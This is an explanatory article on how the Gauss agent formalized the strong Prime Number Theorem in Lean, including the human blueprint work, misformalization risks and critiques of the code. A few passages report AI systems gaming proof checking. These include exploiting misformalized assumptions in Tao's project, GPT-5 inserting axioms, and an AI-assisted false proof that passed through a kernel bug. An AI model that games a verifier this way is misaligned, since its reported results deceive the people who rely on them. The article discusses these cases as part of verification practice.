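# Math Inc's Gauss agent and the formalization of the strong Prime Number Theorem

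## What was the challenge, and what did Math Inc announce?

Gauss is an AI agent that turns written mathematics into proofs that a computer can check. Its maker, the start-up Math Inc, announced on September 11, 2025 that Gauss had completed such a proof of the strong Prime Number Theorem in three weeks. The theorem describes how prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have known it since the 1890s. Before Gauss, no one had completed a proof of the strong form in Lean, the proof-checking language that Gauss uses. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University and Terence Tao of UCLA had made that proof a goal of a public project, "Prime Number Theorem And..." (PNT+), in January 2024. By July 2025 the project's volunteers had proved a weaker version in Lean.

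### Lean, Mathlib and blueprints

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, in 2013. A mathematician states a theorem in Lean and supplies the proof as code, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step. Formalization means rewriting definitions, theorems and proofs in this form, and autoformalization means having an AI system do it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that no researcher can personally verify every result that new work rests on, but a formalized result is safe to build on wherever it was published.

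Formalizing a proof is laborious. Beffara (2024) remarked in *Connecting with EulerProducts/PNT.lean*, a PNT+ thread on the Lean community's Zulip chat, that high-level arguments are often easier to formalize than routine details. Letting epsilon go to zero takes half a line on paper but can easily need a few hundred lines of Lean.

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that the formal statement is the one the mathematician meant. A statement that fails to match the intended meaning is a misformalization, even if its proof is valid. In the Zulip thread *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (2025), Jason Rute gave the toy example of typing 1/2 < 1 into Lean without specifying the kind of number. Lean treats the numbers as whole numbers, where division rounds down, so 1/2 becomes 0 and the kernel accepts a proof that 0 is less than 1.

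Most Lean projects build on Mathlib, a shared, reviewed library that had about 2 million lines in 2025. If Mathlib lacks background theory that a project needs, the project's contributors have to write it. Rewriting the finished code to Mathlib's standards and submitting it to the library is called upstreaming.

Large projects usually start from a blueprint, a detailed human-readable proof split into small linked statements. In *Polymath-type Projects in the age of Formalized Mathematics*, Kontorovich described how this worked in PNT+. Every few weeks he went through the blueprint and posted tasks on Zulip for the statements whose prerequisites were ready. Volunteers claimed a task, wrote the Lean proof and submitted it. Lean had already checked the proof, so he only had to check that the statement was correct.

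### The theorem and its error term

In its simplest form, the Prime Number Theorem gives the number of primes up to x as roughly x/log x, where log is the natural logarithm. Proofs are easier with a weighted count. The von Mangoldt function Λ(n) equals log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The Chebyshev function ψ(x) is the sum of Λ(n) over all n up to x. For example, ψ(10) is the sum over 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, which is log 2520, or about 7.8. The theorem is equivalent to ψ(x)/x tending to 1.

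That leaves open how far ψ(x) can stray from x. The PNT+ blueprint, *Prime Number Theorem And* (2026), has three versions:

- Plain: ψ(x) = x + o(x). The error becomes negligible compared with x, at no stated rate.
- Medium: ψ(x) = x + O(x·exp(−c(log x)^(1/10))).
- Strong: ψ(x) = x + O(x·exp(−c(log x)^(1/2))).

Here c is a positive constant, and O(...) means "at most a constant times". The strong version is the classical one, whose error term dates from 1899.

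Raising the exponent from 1/10 to 1/2 makes the error bound much smaller. With c = 1 for illustration and log x = 100, so that x has 44 digits, the medium bound allows a relative error of exp(−1.58), about 0.2, while the strong bound allows exp(−10), about 0.00005. The gap is less important for most uses than it looks. Kontorovich noted that the medium error already shrinks faster than any power of 1/log x, which he called "plenty for any application".

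### Where the exponents come from

The proofs of both versions use the Riemann zeta function ζ(s), which is the sum of 1/n^s when the real part of s exceeds 1 and extends to every other complex number except s = 1. Its logarithmic derivative encodes the primes, since −ζ′(s)/ζ(s) is the sum of Λ(n)/n^s. Perron's formula recovers ψ(x) from this function as an integral along a vertical line just to the right of 1. On that line x^s has size about x, so estimating the integral directly gives a bound no smaller than the main term, x.

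The remedy is to move the line to the left. As it passes s = 1, where ζ blows up, the integral gains a term of exactly x, the main term. On the new line x^s is smaller, and the remaining integral is the error. But ζ′/ζ also blows up wherever ζ is zero, so the line can move only through a region known to contain no zeros.

Suppose, then, that ζ has no zeros within a distance c/(log T)^k to the left of the line Re s = 1, up to height T. Ignoring smaller factors, two errors remain:

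- the integral along the new line, about x·exp(−c·log x/(log T)^k);
- the parts of the old line above height T, about x/T.

A larger T shrinks the second error and increases the first. They balance when log T = c·log x/(log T)^k, which means (log T)^(k+1) = c·log x. Both errors are then about x·exp(−(c·log x)^(1/(k+1))).

The PNT+ proof of the medium form uses a zero-free region of width A/(log T)^9, where A is a constant, so k = 9 and the exponent is 1/10. For the strong form, the blueprint has a region of width E/log|t| at height t, where E is a constant, so k = 1 and the exponent is 1/2. The Lean proofs also smooth the sharp cut-off at x, because the integral in Perron's formula does not converge absolutely. Smoothing adds another error to balance, which makes the constant c smaller but does not change the exponent.

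### The missing complex analysis

To get from the medium to the strong form, the project therefore needed a wider zero-free region. The tool for this in the blueprint's proof is the Borel-Carathéodory theorem. Let f be analytic (complex-differentiable) on the disc |z| ≤ R, with f(0) = 0, and suppose that the real part of f is at most M > 0 throughout the disc. Then for every r between 0 and R,

|f(z)| ≤ 2Mr/(R − r) whenever |z| ≤ r.

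An upper bound on just the real part of the function on a large disc gives a bound on the function's absolute value on a smaller disc.

The blueprint gives a simple bound on the zeta function, |ζ| ≤ 7 + 2|t| on the disc of radius 1 around 3/2 + it when |t| ≥ 2. Dividing out the nearby zeros leaves a function that has a logarithm, and the real part of that logarithm is at most a constant times log|t|. The Borel-Carathéodory theorem then bounds the logarithm itself, and a companion estimate bounds its derivative. Therefore, near the line Re s = 1, ζ′/ζ equals a sum of terms 1/(s − ρ), one for each nearby zero ρ (counted with multiplicity), plus an error of order log|t|.

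A short classical argument finishes the job. Since 3 + 4cos θ + cos 2θ = 2(1 + cos θ)², it is never negative. Applied to the series for −ζ′/ζ at the points 1 + δ, 1 + δ + it and 1 + δ + 2it, this fact shows that any zero σ + it satisfies

4/(1 + δ − σ) ≤ 3/δ + D·log|t|

for some constant D and every δ between 0 and 1. Choosing δ = 1/(2D·log|t|) gives σ ≤ 1 − 1/(14D·log|t|), which is the region of width E/log|t|.

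None of this is hard by the standards of analytic number theory, but Lean had little of the background. In slides from 2025, Kontorovich called complex analysis one of the least developed areas of Mathlib at the late undergraduate and early graduate level. PNT+ had avoided part of the gap by integrating only over rectangles, which doesn't require a general theory of curves. For the strong form, the project originally planned to use Hadamard factorization, which writes a function as a product over all its zeros. The blueprint identifies this factorization as the bottleneck. Borel-Carathéodory requires only the zeros in one disc at a time.

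### PNT+ up to July 2025

Kontorovich and Tao opened the project on January 31, 2024, with the larger purpose of helping to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. That effort will need the Chebotarev density theorem, a far-reaching relative of the Prime Number Theorem, and Mathlib did not yet have even the latter. They planned three approaches, one for each version of the Prime Number Theorem. Lichtman and Han (2025) describe their result in *Gauss* as "completing a challenge", and the plan supports this description because it included the strong form from the start. Kontorovich, however, called the project "not at all a race".

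The plain theorem was formalized quickly. On April 8, 2024, Beffara reported that the Lean proof no longer depended on any unproved assumption beyond Lean's standard axioms. Progress then slowed. In September, Kontorovich (2024) apologised in *restarting progress* for a long delay, though he and Vláďa Sedláček had spent the summer working on bounds for the zeta function. At the end of October, he posted a task list for the "medium" error term.

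Much of the final work took place at a two-week workshop for 57 early-career researchers, which the Simons Foundation held in New York in June 2025. Until then, Kontorovich told the foundation, the work had depended on software engineers with a few spare hours at the weekend. In the second week, participants worked on the remaining goals eight hours a day for five days, and Kontorovich completed the last step afterwards. The foundation refers only to "the prime number theorem", but it must mean the medium form, because the plain version had been finished for over a year. On July 5 the contributor Alastair Irving still described the medium form as very close to finished. The last message in a thread titled "MediumPNT is Done!" is dated July 29, according to the Zulip Chat Archive's *PrimeNumberTheorem+* index.

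### Earlier formalizations

Lean came late to this theorem. Kontorovich lists four earlier formalizations in other proof assistants:

| Year | People | System |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Jeremy Avigad and colleagues | Isabelle |
| 2009 | John Harrison | HOL Light |
| 2016 | Mario Carneiro | Metamath |
| 2018 | Manuel Eberl and Lawrence Paulson | Isabelle |

When the plain theorem was finished in April 2024, Kontorovich wrote that the stronger form would, as far as he knew, be a first in any system. Within a month, Song and Yao (2024) had proved the strong form in Isabelle, with exponent 1/2 and an explicit constant in the exponential. *Prime Number Theorem with Remainder Term* shows that the number of primes up to x is Li(x) + O(x·exp(−√(log x)/3653)), where Li(x) is the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x. Song and Yao presented it as the first formalized version with an explicit error term. Their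 document dates from May 2024, and the PNT+ index has a thread of May 8 titled "Classical error term in Isabelle!"

Gauss added a Lean proof of the strong Prime Number Theorem, but it was not the first machine-checked proof. An earlier one existed sixteen months before Math Inc's announcement and used the same key tools, including the Borel-Carathéodory theorem and a zero-free region with k = 1.

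The Isabelle work is also a useful comparison for speed. According to Kontorovich's slides, Song and Yao reported in their paper that the formalization took one month. They had a head start because Isabelle's complex analysis library was much bigger than Lean's.

### Math Inc and its announcement

Jesse Michael Han leads Math Inc. He had earlier founded Morph Labs, an AI infrastructure company, and Gauss ran on Morph's cloud service. Jared Duker Lichtman, a number theorist at Stanford, presented the result with Han at MIT a week after the announcement. Christian Szegedy, an AI researcher who had worked at Google and xAI and had long argued for autoformalization, was also part of the company. Math Inc had a grant from expMath, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA to speed up mathematics with AI.

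The announcement made four factual claims about the work:

- **Time.** Gauss completed the proof in three weeks.
- **Size.** The result has about 25,000 lines of Lean and more than 1,000 theorems and definitions. Math, Inc. gives the second figure as about 1,100 on its project page. By line count this is a little over one percent of Mathlib.
- **Computing.** Thousands of agents ran at once, each with its own copy of Lean, and together they took up terabytes of memory.
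- **Human help.** Gauss produced most of the statements and proofs, with what the project page calls "targeted human scaffolding". This chiefly meant a blueprint that people wrote.

The size is easy to confirm because Math Inc published the code. Lean users began running their own tools on it within a day. The company is the only source for the three weeks and the number of agents.

The project page also presents the result as evidence that agents can condense "many months or years" of formalization into a few weeks. PNT+'s eighteen months are a poor measure of how long people would have taken to formalize the strong form, because they include a quiet summer and much weekend work by volunteers, some of them new to Lean. During that time, the project also produced proofs of the plain theorem and several of its consequences, as well as new Fourier analysis for Mathlib.

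## How much of the work did people do?

People chose the proof, wrote it out in small steps and checked the most important Lean statements. Gauss wrote four of the seven main Lean files and repaired the proofs in the other three, which people had adapted from PNT+. Most of the public information about this division of work comes from Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc, who answered questions on the Lean community's Zulip chat after the announcement.

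### The working loop

According to Poiroux, the work went roughly like this:

1. People write the blueprint in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics.
2. Gauss translates a statement from the blueprint into Lean and tries to prove it.
3. If it fails, it ends with an analysis of the reason. The Lean statement may be a misformalization, the step may be too large, or the statement in the blueprint may be false.
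4. A mathematician corrects the blueprint or adds intermediate statements.
5. Gauss tries again.

Gauss mainly worked from the statements that depend on no others up towards the final theorem. Math Inc's term "human supervision" covers step 4 and a manual check of the critical Lean statements.

When asked for an example of a step that was too big, Poiroux named the lemma `I_is_antiderivative`. Judging by the name, it states that a function I, defined as an integral of f, has f as its derivative. The proof of the strong Prime Number Theorem needs a fact of this kind because it takes the logarithm of a function B with no zeros in a disc, and this logarithm is an antiderivative of B′/B.

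The textbook argument is short. Let I(z) be the integral of f from the centre of the disc to z. By Cauchy's theorem, I(z + h) − I(z) is the integral of f along the segment from z to z + h. Dividing this by h gives a value that differs from f(z) by at most the largest value of |f(w) − f(z)| on the segment, which tends to 0 as h does. A mathematician would not usually prove that the segment stays inside the disc or that f is integrable along it, but a Lean proof has to establish both. The lemma ended up with its own section of the blueprint's dependency graph. Poiroux called the mathematician's role in adding the intermediate statements "critical".

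### Who wrote which files?

Poiroux's account of the files agrees with the README in Math Inc.'s *The strong Prime Number Theorem*, the public code repository:

| Files | Origin |
|---|---|
| `PNT1_ComplexAnalysis`, `PNT2_LogDerivative`, `PNT3_RiemannZeta`, `PNT4_ZeroFreeRegion` | Gauss wrote the Lean statements and proofs from the blueprint. |
| `PNT5_StrongPNT`, `Z0`, `ZetaZeroFree` | People adapted them from PNT+, changing a few statements, and used Gauss to repair the proofs. |

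The first four files contain the complex analysis that PNT+ lacked, up to the wider zero-free region. The step from that region to the theorem, where the line of integration moves left, is largely the PNT+ argument for the medium form with a different exponent.

The number theorist Maksym Radziwill, who had worked on the medium proof, wrote in a PNT+ thread that Math Inc had merged "big chunks" of the project's `MediumPNT` file into its own with minor changes. His examples were `I1Bound` and `I3Bound`, which bound pieces of the integral. Math Inc's README acknowledges that the code reuses definitions and some proofs from PNT+.

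It is harder to say how much was new. On September 12, Kontorovich (2025), in *Merging with Morph*, guessed that his project, PNT+, was missing only the Borel-Carathéodory theorem, or about 1,000 of Math Inc's 22,000 lines. Alastair Irving put the missing part at about half of Math Inc's code, because PNT+ also lacked the expansion of ζ′/ζ as a sum over nearby zeros and the application to the zeta function. Irving was also guessing, but his figure covers more of the missing steps.

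Kevin Buzzard, who leads the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, asked whether Math Inc had trained Gauss on PNT+ beforehand. Poiroux replied, "We did not train on the PNT+ project." That rules out one way Gauss could have learned the project's proofs, but Gauss still had PNT+ code to build on. Another user, Matteo Cipollina, asked whether Math Inc had also put a guide to the PNT+ code into Gauss's prompts, but the thread has no reply to him.

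### How detailed was the blueprint?

The README describes the human contribution as a "high-level blueprint". Adam Topaz, a mathematician and Lean user, called that description "pretty generous", because most of the lemmas would be implicit steps in an ordinary proof. He was still impressed by the result. Jason Rute had also noticed that many of the lemmas were basic, and suspected that people had split up harder ones when Gauss got stuck.

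Math Inc.'s blueprint, *Strong PNT* (2025), breaks parts of the proof into very small steps. Lemma 2 is log(t²) = 2 log t, Lemma 11 is cos(−a) = cos(a), and Lemma 145 is e⁰ = 1. The inequality 3 + 4cos θ + cos 2θ ≥ 0, which follows from one line of trigonometry, takes eight lemmas.

The Borel-Carathéodory theorem gives a better idea of the scale. Recall that f is analytic on |z| ≤ R, with f(0) = 0 and real part at most M. The proof uses the function

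g(z) = f(z) / (z(2M − f(z))).

This is analytic on the disc: f(0) = 0 cancels the z, and 2M − f(z) is never zero. Since the real part of f is at most M, f(z) is at least as close to 0 as to 2M, so |f| ≤ |2M − f|. Therefore |g| ≤ 1/R on the circle |z| = R, and by the maximum modulus principle the same bound holds inside it. When |z| = r, this gives

R|f| ≤ r|2M − f| ≤ 2Mr + r|f|,

and rearranging gives |f| ≤ 2Mr/(R − r). The maximum modulus principle then extends the bound to all |z| ≤ r.

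The blueprint follows exactly this argument but splits it into about a hundred numbered items, one of which is that 2a > 0 if a > 0.

Poiroux agreed that the blueprint was dense compared with those of other projects. He added that Gauss's performance improved during the work, so the gaps between statements are larger near the final theorem. Chapter 2 of Math Inc.'s *Strong PNT* partly supports this. Some statements are still trivial, such as that a disc of radius less than 1 lies inside the disc of radius 1, but Lemma 256 is a textbook result: near a zero σ of order m, an analytic function equals (z − σ)^m times an analytic function that is not zero at σ.

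However, the written proofs also get longer. Most proofs in the first part of chapter 1 are blank or just list the earlier lemmas to apply, while many in chapter 2 take a full paragraph and check every hypothesis. Gauss took larger steps in chapter 2, but it also had more guidance for each one.

It is not entirely clear who wrote these paragraphs. Poiroux first said that people had written the blueprint but a language model had generated some of the informal proofs. Less than an hour later, the number theorist Daniel Litt asked how much of the LaTeX people had written, and Poiroux said only that people had written the files. Perhaps he meant that people put the files together and pasted in some generated proofs.

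Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, offers a useful vocabulary for the division of labour. He splits AI-assisted formalization into four roles:

- the Decomposer breaks a mathematical argument into small explicit steps;
- the Translator turns each step into a Lean statement;
- the Solver proves the statements;
- the Conductor works out why an attempt failed and decides what to redo.

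Kontorovich writes that Jared Duker Lichtman was the Decomposer in the Gauss project, while Gauss handled translation and solving autonomously. "Autonomously" is a little strong for the translation, since people checked the critical statements and intervened when one was wrong. Kontorovich does not say who was the Conductor. In Poiroux's account, Gauss and people shared that role. Gauss diagnosed its failures, and people decided how to change the blueprint.

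The Decomposer has to understand the proof in detail. Rute joked that before Math Inc could do Fermat's Last Theorem this way, Lichtman would have to learn the proof. Kontorovich expected that software might eventually take over this role too. For a later result on sphere packing, Math Inc. (2026) reported that Gauss's only input was the original paper.

### Is three weeks against eighteen months a fair comparison?

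Comparing the two projects' timelines doesn't show how much faster Gauss is than people. The volunteers had a quiet summer and worked on weekends, and the projects started from different places. PNT+ began without any version of the theorem in Lean, while Gauss could start from the medium proof, including its definitions and contour argument. Kontorovich wrote on September 12 that Math Inc had told him and Tao about the result some weeks earlier, so Gauss must have finished not long after the volunteers completed the medium form at the end of July.

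Rute pointed out that PNT+ also had a large educational component. He thought earlier formalizers, such as Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison, had probably worked faster and could work much faster today. Song and Yao needed a month to formalize the strong form in Isabelle, which suggests he was right about experts, at least when they have a good library.

One Lean proof also gives some evidence of how long the missing part takes a person. On October 3, 2025, Kontorovich assigned the Borel-Carathéodory theorem to Radziwill, who submitted a Lean proof on October 6. Radziwill followed a written blueprint, as Gauss had, and tried to meet Mathlib's standards. The theorem is only one part of the complex analysis that Gauss formalized, so those three days don't show that a person would have matched Gauss overall. But the comparison with eighteen months makes the job look far bigger than it was.

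Math Inc did not disclose how many computing hours the project used or what it cost. Someone asked about the cost in the Zulip thread and got no answer. The company also did not say how many hours Lichtman and others spent on the blueprint, or whether the three weeks include writing its first draft. Without this information, it is impossible to tell whether Gauss saved labour or money as well as time.

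The comparison has some merit. The strong form had been a PNT+ goal from the start, and the complex analysis was the part the volunteers had not finished. One volunteer, Shuhao Song, had already claimed Borel-Carathéodory as a task, and Kontorovich apologised to Song for his being "scooped". Gauss also had much less library material to work from than Song and Yao had in Isabelle, so it had to build more of the background, yet it took less time. For a mathematician waiting to use a theorem in Lean, calendar time is what matters. A company can run more agents, while a public project has to find volunteers and wait until they have free time.

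Matthew Ballard, another participant in the thread, thought the acceleration would come in filling in the proofs, which AI would do, while experts would still break up the problem and design the structures for it. This describes the work on the strong Prime Number Theorem better than a ratio of eighteen months to three weeks does.

### What did Lean check, and what did people have to check?

Lean checked the proofs, but people had to check that the statements were correctly formalized. Rute asked what Gauss would do when it later tried to use a misformalized lemma, such as 1/2 < 1 misread as a statement about whole numbers. Poiroux replied that misformalizations had happened a few times. Gauss sometimes skipped the bad lemmas in later steps and sometimes used them. Often a misformalized statement could not be proved, and then a person had to step in.

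The same mistake later occurred in PNT+ itself. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an inequality that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, proved very quickly. But Lean had interpreted the exponent in n^(3/2) as a whole number, making the term n^1. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had drafted the formal statement, and Tao blamed himself for not reviewing it carefully enough. He noted that a human formalizer might have been suspicious of how easy the proof was.

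Tao also explained why such errors usually do limited damage. If the final theorem is stated correctly, someone will discover a wrong lemma when trying to apply it. Once the kernel has accepted that theorem, it doesn't matter whether every lemma along the way means what its author intended.

The final statement needs the most care, especially the exponent 1/2 on log x. If the author does not mark the exponent as a real number, Lean rounds it down to 0. Since (log x)^0 is 1, the error term becomes a constant times x, which makes the "strong" theorem weaker than the plain one. The statement is short and uses only standard notions such as the von Mangoldt function, the logarithm and O-notation. Math Inc adapted it from the PNT+ statement of the medium form, so a reader who trusts that statement has little more than the exponent to check.

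Buzzard has since proposed a more systematic test. In November 2026 his blog post, Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), set out four questions to ask about any Lean repository, particularly an AI-generated one. The occasion was OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers the month before. About 290 came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those cases the code did not even state the main theorem of the paper. The table applies his questions, whose wording Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes in full, to the strong PNT code:

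| Question | What is known for this repository |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Math Inc checked the critical statements by hand. There is no published outside review of the final statement. |
| Does the code compile? | Almost certainly, in the Lean version it was written for. Outside users ran tools on it within a day. |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Rute proposed a suitable check, but the thread has no result. |
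| Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? | There is no report of a check with a second kernel. |

Buzzard's example of a mismatch between a formal statement and the intended theorem is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows a, b and c to be 0. It looks right and compiles, but it is false. Checking for a mismatch is very hard for some results. The company Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The statement of the strong Prime Number Theorem is among the easier ones to check.

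**Compiling** can also be a serious obstacle. Buzzard ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores. Math Inc's 25,000 lines don't pose this problem. David Renshaw ran a tool on the repository that looks for shorter proofs at each step, and it only works on code that Lean can process. Kim Morrison found an error in `PNT1_ComplexAnalysis` with a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, but updates often break Lean code, so this does not count against the original proof.

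Lean code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. It might assume an extra axiom, for example, and Ballard recalled Christian Szegedy of Math Inc mentioning that GPT-5 tends to insert axioms into Lean code. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* also warns that someone could redefine the natural numbers so that a statement only looks like a famous theorem. The tool SafeVerify checks the axioms and whether earlier code has changed the meaning of the statement. On September 14, 2025, Rute asked its developer whether it could handle the whole multi-file project, but no answer appears in the thread.

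In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the developers released a fix within an hour of the bug report. The false proof had also passed an outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes `lake check --paranoid`, a command introduced in October 2026 that rechecks a project with four additional kernels. Someone would probably have to update the strong PNT code before running the command on it.

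There is no sign that Gauss exploited a kernel bug or added an axiom. Triggering the July 2026 bug required sending a specially built definition directly to the kernel, bypassing Lean's normal checks, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Song and Yao's Isabelle proof also confirms that the theorem is true. The only untested question is whether Gauss's code is a complete proof of it, and an outsider could easily check that.

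### What has Math Inc not published?

Math Inc published the Lean code and the blueprint, but very little about Gauss itself. Anthony Wang, who attended the talk at MIT, found it interesting but "very light on technical details", with much the same content as the company's website. The missing information includes:

- which language models Gauss used, and whether Math Inc trained any of them or relied on existing ones;
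- how Gauss searches for proofs, and whether it keeps several candidate translations of a statement or commits to the first one it can prove;
- how many attempts failed, and how often a person had to intervene;
- the computing hours, the cost and the human hours.

Participants in the thread guessed at how Gauss worked. Rute thought it might be an agent system built on existing models with little or no extra training, and another user was increasingly certain that it used a tree search. An early version of the blueprint, from before people started splitting up the steps, would be more informative, because comparing it with the final version would show how much help Gauss needed.

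## What did mathematicians think, and was the code useful?

Mathematicians praised the result, but several criticised the code. In the Zulip thread that Poiroux opened for the announcement, Kontorovich called it "a great achievement" that showed how close people were to formalizing mathematics much more rapidly. He added that there were "many caveats" and promised to post them within days. Rute asked Buzzard whether he would be happy or sad if Math Inc overtook his project on Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard answered, "I would be elated!", though he was unsure how well such systems would handle definitions, especially in Mathlib's style.

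Kontorovich never posted the caveats in that thread. The closest he came was in *The Shape of Math To Come*, written the same month, where he calls the result "another significant milestone" but notes that it relied on PNT+ and on human help. He also warns that Mathlib needs "polished, maintainable code" as well as correct proofs to grow.

Kontorovich also disagreed with Christian Szegedy, who led the Gauss team, about misformalization. Szegedy had told him that wrong formal statements don't matter, because people will correct the useful ones when they try to use them and the useless ones do no harm. Kontorovich respected this view but could not endorse it. One of his examples is the statement that for every ε > 0 there is a natural number N with 1/N < ε. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so N = 0 proves it, and the mistake shows up only when someone tries to use the statement to prove that 1/n tends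 to 0. Kontorovich felt personally responsible for every formal statement in his work, whether a person or a machine had translated it.

Tao's later experience partly supports both of them. He runs a project on explicit estimates in number theory, whose Lean code includes many theorems from the literature without proofs. In *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*, Tao (2026) reported that AI systems often exploited mistakes in how these theorems were formalized, since anything can be proved from a false assumption. Reviewers usually noticed that a proof was suspiciously easy, but in a few cases they found the error only after difficult later results had also become mysteriously easy. So people did find the errors through use, as Szegedy expected, but some had already affected other results. Gauss's code was less exposed to this problem because Gauss had to prove its lemmas.

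### What was wrong with the code?

Filippo Nuccio searched Math Inc's code for the words "structure" and "class" and found neither. In Lean, a structure packages several pieces of data, and conditions on them, into one named object. A class is a structure that Lean can find automatically when a theorem needs it. Nuccio thought a human team would have created some structures or classes on a project of this size, as it worked out which concepts were useful. Rute counted about 30 definitions, all of them basic, and suspected that Math Inc had chosen a theorem that needed few new definitions.

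This criticism is partly about the theorem, since the proof deals with familiar objects such as functions, discs and sums. But structures could still have helped by stating repeated assumptions once. In the PNT+ version of the blueprint, Prime Number Theorem And's *Third Approach*, several theorems each assume that f is analytic near the unit disc, that f(0) = 1, and that |f| ≤ B on a smaller disc.

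Other criticisms in Poiroux's thread were more specific:

- **Duplicates.** David Renshaw's tool found that `lem_tsum_norm_vonMangoldt_depends_on_Re_cast` repeats a lemma with the same name minus `_cast`. Two other lemmas followed trivially from existing results.
- **Long proofs.** Matthew Ballard remarked on the "monster proof bodies".
- **Upgrades.** Kim Morrison wanted to see how easily Gauss could update the code to a newer Lean and Mathlib, and called such repairs a "sine qua non" for autoformalizers. Nobody from Math Inc replied to this.

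Irving raised another problem in a thread about merging the code into PNT+. Most linters, the programs Lean projects use to look for signs of poor code, were off in Math Inc's repository. Even the linter for unused variables was off, so some theorems had hypotheses that their proofs never used. Anyone applying such a theorem has to prove the extra hypothesis or edit the theorem.

Wrenna Robson was the harshest critic, calling the abstraction and design "bad to the point of being nearly useless in and of itself", but thought this was surely a matter of training and not a fundamental limit. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa, a software engineer, said AI wrote flat code for him too unless he gave it a file of instructions about structure. Ballard expected that if an expert designed the structure, Gauss could fill in the details. Nobody in the thread tested these ideas on Gauss.

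The problem persisted in mid-2026. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) recounts a post in which Tao said that AI was finishing almost every task in his project within hours, whereas volunteers had needed weeks only a few weeks earlier. But the AI proofs were hundreds of lines longer than human ones and often used the wrong level of abstraction, so reviewing them had become the bottleneck. The article also describes an expert's review of Anthropic's Claude Code's formalization of a theorem in algebraic geometry. In one place, the code should have proved A = B but proved only that B = 0 if A = 0. That was enough for the theorem, but nobody could reuse it for much else.

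People introduced some of the mess in the strong PNT code, through the blueprint and the files adapted from PNT+. Radziwill regretted having "polluted" the PNT+ proof of the medium form with "write-only" code, which nobody can easily read afterwards.

### Why tidy a proof that Lean has accepted?

In the merge thread, Radziwill agreed that a project needs small, well-designed statements. But he asked why, apart from stability and compile time, Mathlib's contributors cared so much about short proofs once the architecture was sound. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so later theorems can't depend on which one a file contains.

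Buzzard replied that stability was a major issue because code that continually breaks slows everyone down. Lean's developers don't try to keep new versions compatible with old code, and people spend a lot of time every day keeping Mathlib working. Lawrence Wu guessed that Math Inc's code took orders of magnitude longer to compile than it needed to. Ruben Van de Velde said that a long proof often contains a separate result that deserves its own lemma, and that steps that are trivial on paper shouldn't need much code, though Mathlib doesn't require the shortest possible proof.

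Radziwill's point was a good one for isolated technical lemmas. Kontorovich had used DeepMind's AlphaProof to show that |ζ(s)| ≥ 1 near s = 1, and even experts could barely understand the proof. He didn't mind, because the code was not going into Mathlib yet and he knew the fact was true. Tao was also happy to leave routine lemmas to any tool that worked. But he wanted people to write or reorganise the higher-level proofs, because PNT+ might later generalise them to the Chebotarev density theorem.

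### What happened when PNT+ tried to use it?

The day after the announcement, Kontorovich asked for a volunteer to merge the result into PNT+. He expected to need only a small part of the code. The repository had no licence at first, but Jesse Han confirmed that PNT+ could take anything it found useful. Irving expected to need much more of the code and saw little value in copying it without a major clean-up. He called the clean-up "a fairly thankless task", given the number of small lemmas. Tao suggested writing a new blueprint for human formalizers, using Math Inc's blueprint as inspiration and its code as a source for the more technical steps.

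A volunteer, Preston T, offered to bring the LaTeX blueprint into PNT+, and people began proving its steps again. Radziwill started with the Borel-Carathéodory theorem, then took on the bound for the derivative. Reworking that proof gave a much better result.

Let f be analytic on |z| ≤ R, with f(0) = 0 and real part at most M. The aim is to bound |f′(z)| when |z| ≤ r < R. The blueprint uses Cauchy's formula on a circle of radius r′ between r and R:

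f′(z) = (1/2π) ∫ w·f(w)/(w − z)² dt, with w = r′e^(it) and t from 0 to 2π.

On this circle, the Borel-Carathéodory theorem gives |f(w)| ≤ 2Mr′/(R − r′). Also, |w − z| is at least r′ − r. Therefore

|f′(z)| ≤ 2M(r′)²/((R − r′)(r′ − r)²).

Choosing r′ halfway between r and R gives 4M(R + r)²/(R − r)³, which the blueprint rounds up to 16MR²/(R − r)³. Radziwill proved the bound

|f′(z)| ≤ 2M(R + r)/(R − r)².

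With R = 1, r = 1/2 and M = 1, this is 12, while the blueprint's bound is 128. Some of the difference comes from replacing R + r with 2R, which raises the bound from 72 to 128. More of it comes from assuming every point on the circle is as close to z as the nearest one could be. Averaging 1/|w − z|² around the same circle would reduce the 72 to 14.4.

The improvement makes no real difference to the strong Prime Number Theorem, because the proof uses discs of fixed size and the theorem leaves its constants unspecified. It would matter more in work on explicit estimates, which aims to find good values for the constants.

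Progress then slowed. In a January thread, Lean Zulip's *Math-Inc Pulls* (2026), Steven Rossi asked whether PNT+ still needed its own version of the derivative bound, which he was about to formalize. He asked because the blueprint marked this step as coming from Math Inc. Radziwill had finished a proof but had never submitted it to the project. His proof of the Borel-Carathéodory theorem had been waiting at Mathlib for almost three months. Van de Velde said it wasn't even in the review queue, because it still needed updating to the new module system.

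Irving also found an argument in the PNT+ blueprint that wrongly took the logarithm of an analytic function directly, although the complex logarithm has many values. The correct method is to construct the logarithm as an antiderivative, the kind of step that Gauss had needed extra lemmas to prove. By then Mathlib had a result that supplied the antiderivative, but that result may not have existed when Gauss did the work. Gauss's version can't have the same gap because Lean checked it.

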